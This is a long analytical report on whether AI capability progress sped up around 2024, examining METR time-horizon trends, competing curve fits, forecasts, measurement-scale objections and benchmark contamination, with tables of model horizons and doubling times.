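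*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that pretraining progress has sped up as well. The paper fits two segments to OpenAI's figures for how well its base models predict the company's own code. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. RL can't have caused this directly, because pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out.

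This break could still be a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with a stock of unused computing power. Two years of lost progress at the old average rate would not explain the whole drop, because six months at the new rate reduces the loss as much as three and a half years at the old one. But the old average of 0.022 a year includes the stalled years, so normal progress may have been faster, and the unused computing power could account for the rest. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

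### A break that came before reasoning models

If reasoning models caused the change in METR's trend, the change should not have come before them. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong analysis, fitted two joined segments and found that the faster trend began around February or March 2024. OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until September, and several models without reasoning training were already on the faster line. The author found two other causes less likely. Training on human feedback came too early to explain the break, because OpenAI had already used it for InstructGPT, released in 2022. An industry secret important enough to change the trend permanently would probably have leaked.

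Part of the answer may be that the estimated date of the break is wrong. That date is uncertain by more than a year, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places the break in METR's series later, in October 2024, just after o1-preview. It estimates that growth was 40% faster from then on, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

A fit with joined segments can also put the break too early if the real change included a jump. Suppose that in mid-September 2024 the trend jumped by half a doubling and its doubling time fell from seven months to four. The new line, extended backwards, meets the old one in late April, 4.7 months before the jump. That gap is the size of the jump divided by the change in slope (c/b₂ = 0.5/0.107). Joined segments can bend but not jump, so the best fit tends to put the bend near that crossing. Late April happens to be the median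 date in the LessWrong analysis. But the half-doubling is only an assumption, and a jump half that size would put the crossing in early July. Models released between the crossing and the jump would also pull the estimate later.

The same example shows why a few earlier models on the faster line prove little. Between April and September, the two lines are never more than half a doubling apart, which is within the usual scatter, so GPT-4o (May) and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) could fit either line.

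The second Claude 3.5 Sonnet is harder to explain as part of a one-off jump from reasoning models. It came out in October 2024 without long-reasoning training and had a horizon of 29 minutes. Six weeks later, o1 reached 39 minutes. At a four-month doubling time, 29 minutes would grow to about 37 in six weeks, so the two models are on nearly the same fast trend line. One commenter replied that Anthropic may have used RL on this model family without teaching it to write out long reasoning, since the first 3.5 Sonnet was already unusually good at software engineering. Others pointed to cleaner training data and a growing share of software-related material. If they are right, the change began with training methods that reasoning models later shared, and o1-preview's release date does not mark its start.

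Another commenter suggested fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest, with no break date. The author did this, including models that hadn't set records, and came to regard reasoning as a good explanation. The author also noted that developers might have expanded RL at the same time. Epoch AI later used a similar split and found both a jump and a steeper slope for reasoning models.

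Splitting a trend by type of model can hide a change within one of the groups. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. But the 6-point rate averages a year of almost no change and a year in which the best score rose 11 points. Among these models, the best score went from 126.2 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 126.5 (Claude 3 Opus, February 2024), then to 137.6 (GPT-4.5, February 2025).

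So models without reasoning training sped up too, at about the time of the best-fitting breaks. The new training methods may already have been improving models in early 2024. It may also be that GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it came out and rivals needed a year to catch up, in which case the break marks the end of a stall. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score was near the bottom of that range, there was no stall, and the record rose by more than 5 points in the first year as well.

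## Which trend predicted later models

If the fast growth of 2024 was luck or a brief catch-up, later models should have drifted back towards the old pace. A curve chosen after seeing the data can fit the noise along with the trend, so later models test it better than a close fit to earlier ones does. For example, the S-curve that best fitted METR's record-setting models up to November 2025 levelled off at a time horizon of roughly 200 minutes (3.3 hours), but the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, starts at 5.3 hours.

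Testing the two trends on later models also avoids the problem of hindsight. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues published doubling times of 212 days for the whole period and 104 days for 2024 alone, and neither estimate used data from models released after that.

### Two lines drawn from early 2025

The simplest test starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which held the record when METR published its first chart. Its horizon in METR's revised suite is 60 minutes. After t months, a seven-month doubling time predicts a record of 60 × 2^(t/7) minutes, and a four-month doubling time predicts 60 × 2^(t/4). For late March 2026, 13 months later, the predicted records are 3.6 and 9.5 hours.

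| Model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Seven-month line | Four-month line | Measured horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.4 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12.0 hours (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13.4 | 3.8 hours | 10.1 hours | at least 16 hours (8.5–55) |

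The seven-month line is below the whole interval for all four models, and the four-month line is inside all four.

The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 date from January 2026, before METR's correction in March. That correction lowered recent horizons by at most 20%, so GPT-5's would still be at least 2.9 hours and Opus 4.5's at least 4.3 hours. Two days after the correction, Cotra put Opus 4.5 at about five hours. If the lower bounds of both models' intervals also fell by 20%, the seven-month trend line would fall just inside them. The evidence against the seven-month doubling time therefore depends mostly on the two models from 2026.

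All four measurements in the table are also above the four-month line. The 104-day estimate would have done better, predicting 3.0, 6.2, 10.0 and 15.1 hours. The first three are within about 20% of the measured values, and the last is just under the minimum for Mythos Preview. Some of that accuracy must be luck, because so few models from a single year could not have determined the doubling time to within a month.

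### A noisy start and a low ceiling

Both lines inherit any error in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, whose interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the 60-minute estimate depends on the model's failures on a handful of longer tasks. The estimate may therefore be too low.

Starting the seven-month line at 106 minutes raises its predictions to 3.0, 4.3, 5.4 and 6.6 hours. The first three are inside the measured intervals, the third only barely, but the fourth, for Mythos Preview, is still too low. Starting from o3, which had a 121-minute horizon in April 2025, gives nearly the same result. The seven-month line predicts 5.3 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.4 hours for Mythos Preview, and the four-month line predicts 10.8 and 15.3 hours.

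An error in the starting value could explain much of the gap, but only a very large error could explain all of it. For the seven-month line to reach 12 hours by the release of Opus 4.6, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have needed a horizon of 3.9 hours, more than twice the top of its interval. If the true starting value were instead as low as 32 minutes, even the four-month line would fall below all four intervals, and growth would have been faster than that line predicts.

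The other weakness is that METR's revised suite has few long tasks, and none longer than 30 hours. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. With so few tasks left that the model always fails, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%.

METR's March note on modelling assumptions shows how low the horizon of Opus 4.6 could plausibly be. Using only private tasks, adjusting for noise in the task lengths, and allowing for occasional failures on trivial tasks lowers the estimate from 12 hours to 5 hours and 9 minutes. That is between the two lines and corresponds to a doubling time of 4.8 months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is a harsh estimate because it applies all three corrections at once.

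For Mythos Preview, the ceiling mainly makes it hard to tell how fast progress has been. With the starting point fixed at 60 minutes, its interval of 8.5 to 55 hours is consistent with doubling times from 2.3 to 4.3 months. METR treats all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, so the part of the interval above that level deserves little weight as a measurement, but nothing rules it out.

The four comparisons are also far from independent. They share a starting point and a set of tasks, so if the longest tasks are easier than their listed times suggest, both 2026 models look stronger than they are. METR's November 2026 update reduces this problem by using much longer tasks. By then the seven-month line had reached about 8 hours and the other line about 37. Faisal reports a work-week horizon of roughly 40 hours for recent models. That figure is second-hand, but it would have to be five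 times too high to match the seven-month line.

### Forecasts made in advance

Some predictions made before the results came in were too high, and others were too low. Before GPT-5's release, Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that larger reinforcement learning runs would drive very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. Reaching that from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes would have required a doubling every 1.8 months. GPT-5's horizon was less than four hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump.

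Cotra made the opposite mistake in January 2026, with a forecast that was too low. At the long-run rate, the record time horizon, then five hours, would have grown to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the recent pace might have been faster, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance each of less than about 15 hours and more than about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, half that median. Cotra then predicted a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of 2026, if horizons that long could still be measured.

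If Faisal's figure is about right, the November record was near the top of Cotra's January range and well short of 100 hours, so the January forecast was closer than the one that replaced it. The Opus 4.6 result was a single noisy measurement near the suite's ceiling, the kind most likely to overstate a trend. But newer models may well score higher, and 100 hours on the old suite may not be equivalent to 100 hours on the new one.

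### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight candidate curves, not just two straight lines, on four measures of capability. The measures included the logarithm of METR's time horizon on the revised suite and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022.

Epoch AI built the remaining two measures itself. The third, a mathematics index, combines results on individual questions from several benchmarks, from school competition problems to the research-level FrontierMath. The fourth comes from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models must write working machine-learning code. Both indexes estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, which allows models tested on different questions to be placed on the same scale.

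The candidates run roughly from slow to fast growth, where y is the capability score and t is time in years:

| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | A straight line or a line with one breakpoint, whichever BIC prefers |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
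| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b e^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b / (t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

On METR's logarithmic scale, the exponential curve means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

To test each curve's forecasts, Epoch AI fitted it to the data up to a cutoff date, predicted the later results and recorded the error. It then added the next observation and repeated the process until the data ran out. The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the capabilities index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI computed errors for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month error as its main measure in advance, so that it could not later pick whichever period favoured a particular curve.

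How often companies release models can distort such a test, because splitting one improvement into three releases creates three data points. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways. The first kept only record-setting models, and the second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best score available on each day, which stays flat between records. The fourth drew a straight line between one record and the next, so that several releases close together would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions held under all four.

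On the capabilities index, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single line fitted from 2023 onward. The reasoning split was the best predictor across the three, with both a one-off jump for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep as for other models. The jump alone was not enough, which counts against the view that reasoning models raised the level once without changing the pace.

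Epoch AI checked how firmly the split won by repeating the comparison after deleting one observation at a time or, for the daily data, a consecutive tenth of the series. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials was also counted among the best performers. On each individual measure, several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. It describes the procedure as an approximate way to see which curves come close, not a formal statistical test.

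There are further reasons for caution about the winner. Although the forecasts were made without later data, the candidates were chosen with knowledge of it. Nobody in early 2024 would have proposed separate lines for reasoning models, because there were none, and the split could have improved only the later forecasts. The forecasts also overlap, so one strong model affects the errors of many successive forecasts, and the period from January 2024 to April 2026 contains only four separate six-month periods. Apart from the split and the piecewise line, every candidate was either straight or accelerating, so the comparison did not test whether progress was levelling off along an S-curve.

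Splitting the models into reasoning and non-reasoning types does not establish the cause either. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers were scaling up reinforcement learning and the computing power used to answer each question over the same few months. Nearly all the later record-setters were reasoning models, so splitting by type is nearly the same as splitting by date.

WeirdML V2 was the only measure for which a single straight line predicted later results best, and it showed no sign of a speed-up. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. The other three measures are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily reward correct ones. If that explains the difference, the acceleration is real but covers a narrower range of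 tasks than the headline results suggest.

WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a straight line could easily predict later models best even after a real speed-up. The result is a reason to doubt that every capability accelerated, but it is weak evidence that the skill WeirdML measures did not.

### Why the new curve stays unknown

Rejecting the old pace does not tell anyone what replaced it. In February 2026, Jonas Moss showed this in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the Bayesian reanalysis that gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1) on the revised suite. The method comes from educational testing, where a student's score depends on how hard the exam questions happened to be. Each AI model has an ability, and each task has a difficulty that rises with the logarithm of the human time, plus a random amount because tasks of equal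 length are not equally hard. (That steady rise is itself an assumption, which Fithian's later analysis disputes for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.)

Moss then made ability follow one of four curves over time. A straight line gives exponential growth in the time horizon. A quadratic makes growth accelerate, a power law can accelerate or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fitted about equally well. Their forecasts did not agree at all:

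| Curve | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

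The dates imply a calendar month of about 730 hours, over four times the 167-hour work month that Kwa and colleagues used. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

Moss compared the fits with a leave-one-out score, which measures how well a curve predicts each result when fitted to all the others. This is a weaker test than Epoch AI's, because results from later models remain in the fit. Two curves that match between 2023 and 2025 will predict a missing result from that period equally well, even if they are far apart in 2030.

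The old rate is much easier to reject than the new curve is to identify, because rejecting the old rate requires only the average slope over the period, while identifying the curve requires the change in slope within it. For 11 models over 32 months with a scatter of half a doubling, the usual formula, (s / L) × √(12 / n), gives the average slope a standard error of 0.016 doublings a month, where s is the scatter, L is the length of the period and n is the number of models. For the change in slope from start to end, 720 replaces the 12, so the standard error is nearly eight times as large, at 0.13. A doubling time of 4.3 months is a slope of 0.233, more than five standard errors above the seven-month trend's slope of 0.143. But if the doubling time had shortened steadily from 5.9 months at the start of the period to 3.4 at the end, the change in slope would be only one standard error from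 zero.

S-curve fits are even more sensitive to small differences in the data, which METR gives as a reason not to fit one. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

A METR researcher replied to Moss that METR had data going back to GPT-2, and that most of Moss's curves would probably fit those early years badly. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined data from both suites. The scores were still close, but including the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fitted well. Moss considered this kink well known and saw little reason to include such old models in a forecast.

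Moss thought that a kinked trend, with two lines meeting around the release of o1, would look better than a single line on METR's original chart, but did not fit the kinked trend because the programs took a long time to run. All four of Moss's curves are smooth, so their near-tie is not evidence against a break in the trend.

The replies also addressed Moss's claim that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold. Moss had argued that METR measures success on a task of typical difficulty for its length, when it would be more useful to measure average success over all tasks of that length, including unusually hard ones. METR's researcher answered that its curves are fitted to all the tasks of each length and are therefore closer to the average. For the newest model in the comparison, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's estimates were about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty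 and 5 minutes for the average over all tasks. Moss withdrew the description of METR's method but not the 5-minute estimate.

A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suggested that the disagreement probably arose because Moss had pooled tasks that people had been timed on with tasks whose lengths researchers had only estimated. Errors in the estimates would then look like real differences in difficulty and lower the 80% horizon. The dispute greatly affects estimates of what a model can do reliably, but it has much less effect on estimates of the rate of progress.

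## Whether the measuring scale creates the speed-up

The faster trend line predicted later models better than the old one did, but both the predictions and the measurements were in minutes of human working time. Steady growth in that unit means steady progress only if every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. If some doublings add less difficulty than others, the horizon of AI that improves at a constant rate will grow slowly at some levels and quickly at others, which an analyst could easily mistake for a change in the rate of improvement.

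### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's method assumes equal steps. In October 2026 Drew Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in their reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The simpler version of their method sets

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where t is the human time for a task, α is an AI model's ability, and β is the same for all of them. The function f converts human time into difficulty. METR makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian use a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and require only that it never falls as tasks get longer. METR had already tried splines, but with a separate one for each AI model, and they predicted no better than straight lines. A single shared curve can draw on all the data at once.

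The fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the curve, and allows a model's repeated attempts at a task to be correlated. All the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they were independent.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

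Nguyen and Fithian checked the curve by repeatedly setting aside a fifth of the task families and predicting the results on them. Both versions of the curve beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of these the new horizon was outside METR's 95% interval. For the strongest models, the curved and straight versions almost coincide.

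To see how a flat stretch could affect the trend, suppose AI improves steadily, at a rate that doubles the horizon every seven months wherever the scale is even. Suppose also that the 3.9 doublings between 2 and 30 minutes are together only as hard as one ordinary doubling. The horizon would then cross that stretch in seven months, doubling every 1.8 months, before returning to its old pace. Once enough later models had come out, this would look like a one-off jump of 2.9 doublings on the chart rather than a lasting change in rate.

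The leading models crossed the stretch at a suspicious time:

| Model | Released | Horizon on the revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | about 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | June 2024 | 11 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 19 minutes |
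| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | October 2024 | 20 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 38 minutes |

Nearly all of the crossing took place between March and December 2024. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon doubled 3.2 times in nine months, or once every 2.8 months. The first hint of a speed-up was METR's suggestion that the horizon might have doubled every four months in 2024. That suggestion came largely from this part of the scale, so a flat stretch here would weaken it more than any other evidence for a speed-up.

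The models before and after the crossing fit this explanation less well. The horizon hardly rose in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, although even a small improvement on a flat stretch should have raised it a lot.

After o1, growth should have returned to the old pace. At one doubling every seven months, o1's 38-minute horizon would have grown to about 2.5 hours by the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR measured 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5.3 hours. The old pace would reach even that lower limit only if o1's true horizon were more than twice the measured one.

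Errors in the estimated lengths of the longest tasks could also stretch the top of the scale. But Opus 4.6 would fall back on the earlier trend line only if tasks listed at 12 hours actually took people about 2.5 hours. Individual estimates could be that far off, but it is much less likely that most of them are too high by that much.

### Ability scores without minutes

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores, α, directly. Their method still uses human time to help estimate each task's difficulty, but they did not convert the ability scores back into minutes, so the flat stretch can't exaggerate the gains. After they shifted and rescaled the scores to fit METR's chart, the two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). The scores matched METR's horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did.

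The close linear fit between METR's horizons and the ability scores (R² of 0.996) is strong evidence that the flat stretch did not create the bend. Shifting a series and multiplying it by a constant can't add or remove a bend, so any large bend in the horizons must also be in the ability scores. For a series as spread out as METR's, that R² leaves a typical gap of about a quarter of a doubling. A switch from a seven-month doubling time to a four-month one would add about two doublings in 20 months, far more than that gap.

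The match is so close because METR's straight-line method uses results from all the tasks, but the flat stretch covers only some of them. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that the method may in effect measure ability, even though METR reports the result as a time. The warning about the easy step from 3 to 30 minutes therefore applies more to the corrected horizons than to the ones METR published.

The paper does not test for a break in the trend or dispute the exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the nearly straight relation to continue beyond the current 30-hour limit, so a new flat or steep stretch could distort the trend on METR's newer, longer tasks.

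### The same models on different tasks

METR's move to the revised suite in January 2026 was a kind of natural experiment, because the tasks changed while the models stayed the same. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or the estimated human time of 53 others. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell sharply, GPT-5's rose, and the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

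METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. It had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and it describes the change as a natural result of updating the pool. The measured rate of progress therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

When METR changed some of its tasks, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, making the slope 26% steeper. That is about a third of the disputed speed-up, since shortening the doubling time from seven months to four makes the slope 75% steeper. Some of the difference comes from the choice of models, because METR retested only 14. With just GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which have horizons on both suites, the slope became 13% steeper.

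The change also made the trend more bent. METR did not retest GPT-2, so its horizon, taken here as two seconds, is the same in both columns:

| Average doubling time | First suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 6.7 months | 7.3 months |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 months | 5.0 months |

Growth after GPT-4 was about 20% faster than before it on the first suite, and almost 50% faster on the revised suite. Lowering GPT-4's horizon flattens the trend before it and steepens the trend after it. METR noticed this in its own fit, which became slightly less linear when it combined old horizons for the early models with new ones for the rest. Comparing growth before and after GPT-4 on the combined series relies heavily on the point where the two suites meet.

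However, the speed-up within the recent data hardly changed. On the first suite, the doubling time for models since 2024 was 66% of the doubling time since 2023 (109 days against 165). On the revised suite, it was 68% (89 days against 131). The two suites share most of their tasks, so the similar results are limited confirmation, but they suggest that the new tasks changed the overall rate more than they changed the speed-up after 2023.

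### Whether capability has a unit at all

A deeper objection is that no scale of AI capability has equal steps. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, contrasts capability with temperature. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any starting point, so it makes sense to ask whether warming has sped up. But someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who scores 4. Test scores can usually rank AI models, but they can't show whether one improvement was larger than another, which a claim of acceleration requires. An earlier forum post, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, also criticises people who look for speed-ups in plots of benchmark scores.

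Measuring capability in minutes doesn't solve the problem. The time horizon more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, so if capability were proportional to the horizon, that step would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, which Lewis finds absurd.

Taking logarithms avoids the absurdity, but Lewis notes that the logarithm of the horizon is little more than a test score. Each doubling means passing about another 6% of METR's 228 tasks, or roughly 14. A seven-month doubling time therefore means passing about 23 more tasks a year, and a four-month doubling time means about 41. Whether this increase counts as faster progress depends on whether the additional tasks are as hard to gain as the earlier ones were.

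Lewis offers an explanation for the break in 2024. METR's suite combines 66 very short tasks, called SWAA, with longer ones that come mostly from the HCAST collection. A long task resembles a chain of short ones, so a small improvement in each step can greatly improve the chance of completing the whole task. If a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten steps rises from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement would therefore raise scores faster once models had mastered the short tasks and further gains came from the long ones. Lewis finds that scores on METR's suite start to rise faster at about that point.

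The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, could have the same problem. Many new benchmarks came out from 2024 on, mainly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that these separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. Epoch AI dates the break in the ECI to April 2024 and the break in METR's series to October 2024, and treats the two as consistent. Lewis suggests that both breaks may come from a decision to "start giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models". If so, their agreement is not independent confirmation of a speed-up.

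The way researchers make tests gives some support for this. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mainly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. A change in what models are good at can therefore change the tests too.

Lewis calls the evidence "far from conclusive". The newer benchmarks may in fact be sharper, and the ECI's method is designed to correct for differences in sharpness. Older benchmarks may also look less sharp only because most of the models tested on them are recent and score near the maximum. In a reply to a reader, Lewis guessed that the speed-up in the ECI would survive other reasonable choices of curve, and would shrink only mildly if each model were scored on benchmarks older than the model. The second guess is a substantial concession, because nobody could have designed a benchmark around a model that didn't exist yet,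 but Lewis had not run that test.

In METR's series, the timing counts against Lewis's explanation. All the tasks under a minute are SWAA tasks, and GPT-4 already had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. If moving on to longer tasks had caused the speed-up, growth should have risen then, but the horizon stayed flat for a year. Leaving out the SWAA tasks also changes the horizons by less than 10%, according to METR, or about a seventh of a doubling.

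The argument is much stronger against comparisons with the years before GPT-4. METR can measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 only because of the SWAA tasks, so the old seven-month pace and the recent pace come largely from different kinds of task. Nguyen and Fithian can't rule out that this difference distorts the comparison, since their method assumes that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Estimating a separate sharpness for each task would be the most direct test of Lewis's idea on METR's data. METR lists this among the changes it considers reasonable but did not try.

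Models behind the frontier provide a rougher test of whether an uneven scale causes the bend. If it does, every group of models should speed up at the same horizon, whatever the date. METR's horizon estimates for Chinese open-weight models on the first suite rise from 2 minutes (Qwen2-72B, June 2024) to 18 minutes (DeepSeek-V3, December 2024) and 58 minutes (Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025). The doubling time lengthened from about two months up to DeepSeek-V3 to about six months after it.

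A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes would produce this pattern, and the leading models did not slow down in the same way. But three models from three companies, each with an uncertain horizon, are weak evidence. DeepSeek-V3 was also much larger than Qwen2-72B, which could explain the fast growth by itself.

One reader replied to Lewis that even temperature scales are partly a matter of convention, and that scientists and engineers use imperfect measures as long as these predict the outcomes they care about. By that standard the time horizon does fairly well, because the faster trend line predicted the horizons of later models. Someone who wants to know when AI will be able to do month-long software tasks can measure time horizons in minutes and doesn't need a unit of capability. Lewis's objection is stronger against the broader claim that AI progress as a whole sped up.

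### Training on the kind of task in the test

A perfectly even scale can still mislead if developers train their models for the kind of task it contains. A computer can score METR's tasks, and any task a computer can score can also be used for reinforcement learning. METR says that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, it would essentially have to build more realistic exercises than the AI companies do, which is hard. Companies greatly expanded this kind of training around the time of the suspected break, so the growth of horizons on METR's tasks could have sped up while progress on other work did not.

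In the crudest version of the problem, models would have already seen the test tasks. Descriptions or solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks: one SWAA task, 28 from HCAST, and all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. When METR left these out, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, some up and some down, with the exception of Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell much more. The 80% horizons changed more, and many recent models did somewhat worse without the public tasks.

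*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that later models have had more opportunity to see the tasks. The contributor's own task dates from April 2024, just before GPT-4o, where the steeper trend seemed to begin. When the contributor reran the original analysis with only private HCAST tasks and the SWAA tasks, the forecast date for month-long tasks became half a year later using all models, and two years later using only models from GPT-4o onward.

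The recent trend slowed more than the long-run trend, as it would if public tasks had contributed to the speed-up. But recent trends vary more by chance, especially with so few private tasks. One of the METR paper's authors ran a similar check over the whole period and got a doubling time of roughly eight months, with very wide error bars.

Even when tasks are kept private, a company can still train on thousands of similar ones. Such training makes models better at this kind of work, so the higher scores reflect real improvement, but they are misleading as evidence about tasks that are harder to grade. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

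A gap like this affects the doubling time only if it changes over time. If every model's horizon on real work were a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks, the trend line would be lower but just as steep. To create a false speed-up, training would have to widen the gap from 2024 on. That is plausible, but a lower score under human judgment doesn't show it unless the comparison covers models from before and after the break.

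METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to other areas, such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at different levels. Training for software tests is therefore unlikely to explain the growth as a whole, but these results provide little evidence about a change in 2024.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to the WeirdML benchmark, which uses deliberately unusual problems that companies are less likely to have trained their models for. It finds that the horizon doubled about every five months between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Growth can evidently be faster than the old seven-month pace even on unfamiliar tasks. But these problems still involve writing machine-learning code, so much of the same training would improve performance on them.

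## Whether other capability measures sped up too

If AI progress sped up in 2024, the change should also appear on measures that don't use METR's tasks. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, shows a speed-up at least as large at about the same time. But the index covers mostly the same models as METR's chart, so it is better evidence against a fault in METR's tasks than against a chance run of strong releases. Several organisations have reported on whether progress sped up again in 2026. The data support a further speed-up fairly well for Anthropic's models, less well for the frontier as a whole, and not at all for Google's.

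### What a second measure can rule out

METR's trend could show a misleading speedup if its tasks were unrepresentative, or if several unusually strong models happened to come out close together. A measure built from different tasks can check for the first problem but not the second, because the models' release dates are the same whichever tasks are used.

Suppose two measures each give an estimate of the change in pace, with errors of equal size and a correlation of r between those errors. Averaging the two estimates is then worth

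2 / (1 + r)

independent estimates. With no correlation, the second measure doubles the evidence. With a correlation of 0.8, the pair is worth only 1.1 independent estimates.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can't follow AI progress for long, because weak models all score near 0% and strong ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

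score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The curve has the same S-shape as METR's, but D comes from AI models' benchmark scores, not from how long people take to complete tasks. Errors in human task times therefore can't affect the ECI.

WeirdML and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes (α), 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together without using release dates, so the method doesn't itself make scores rise over time.

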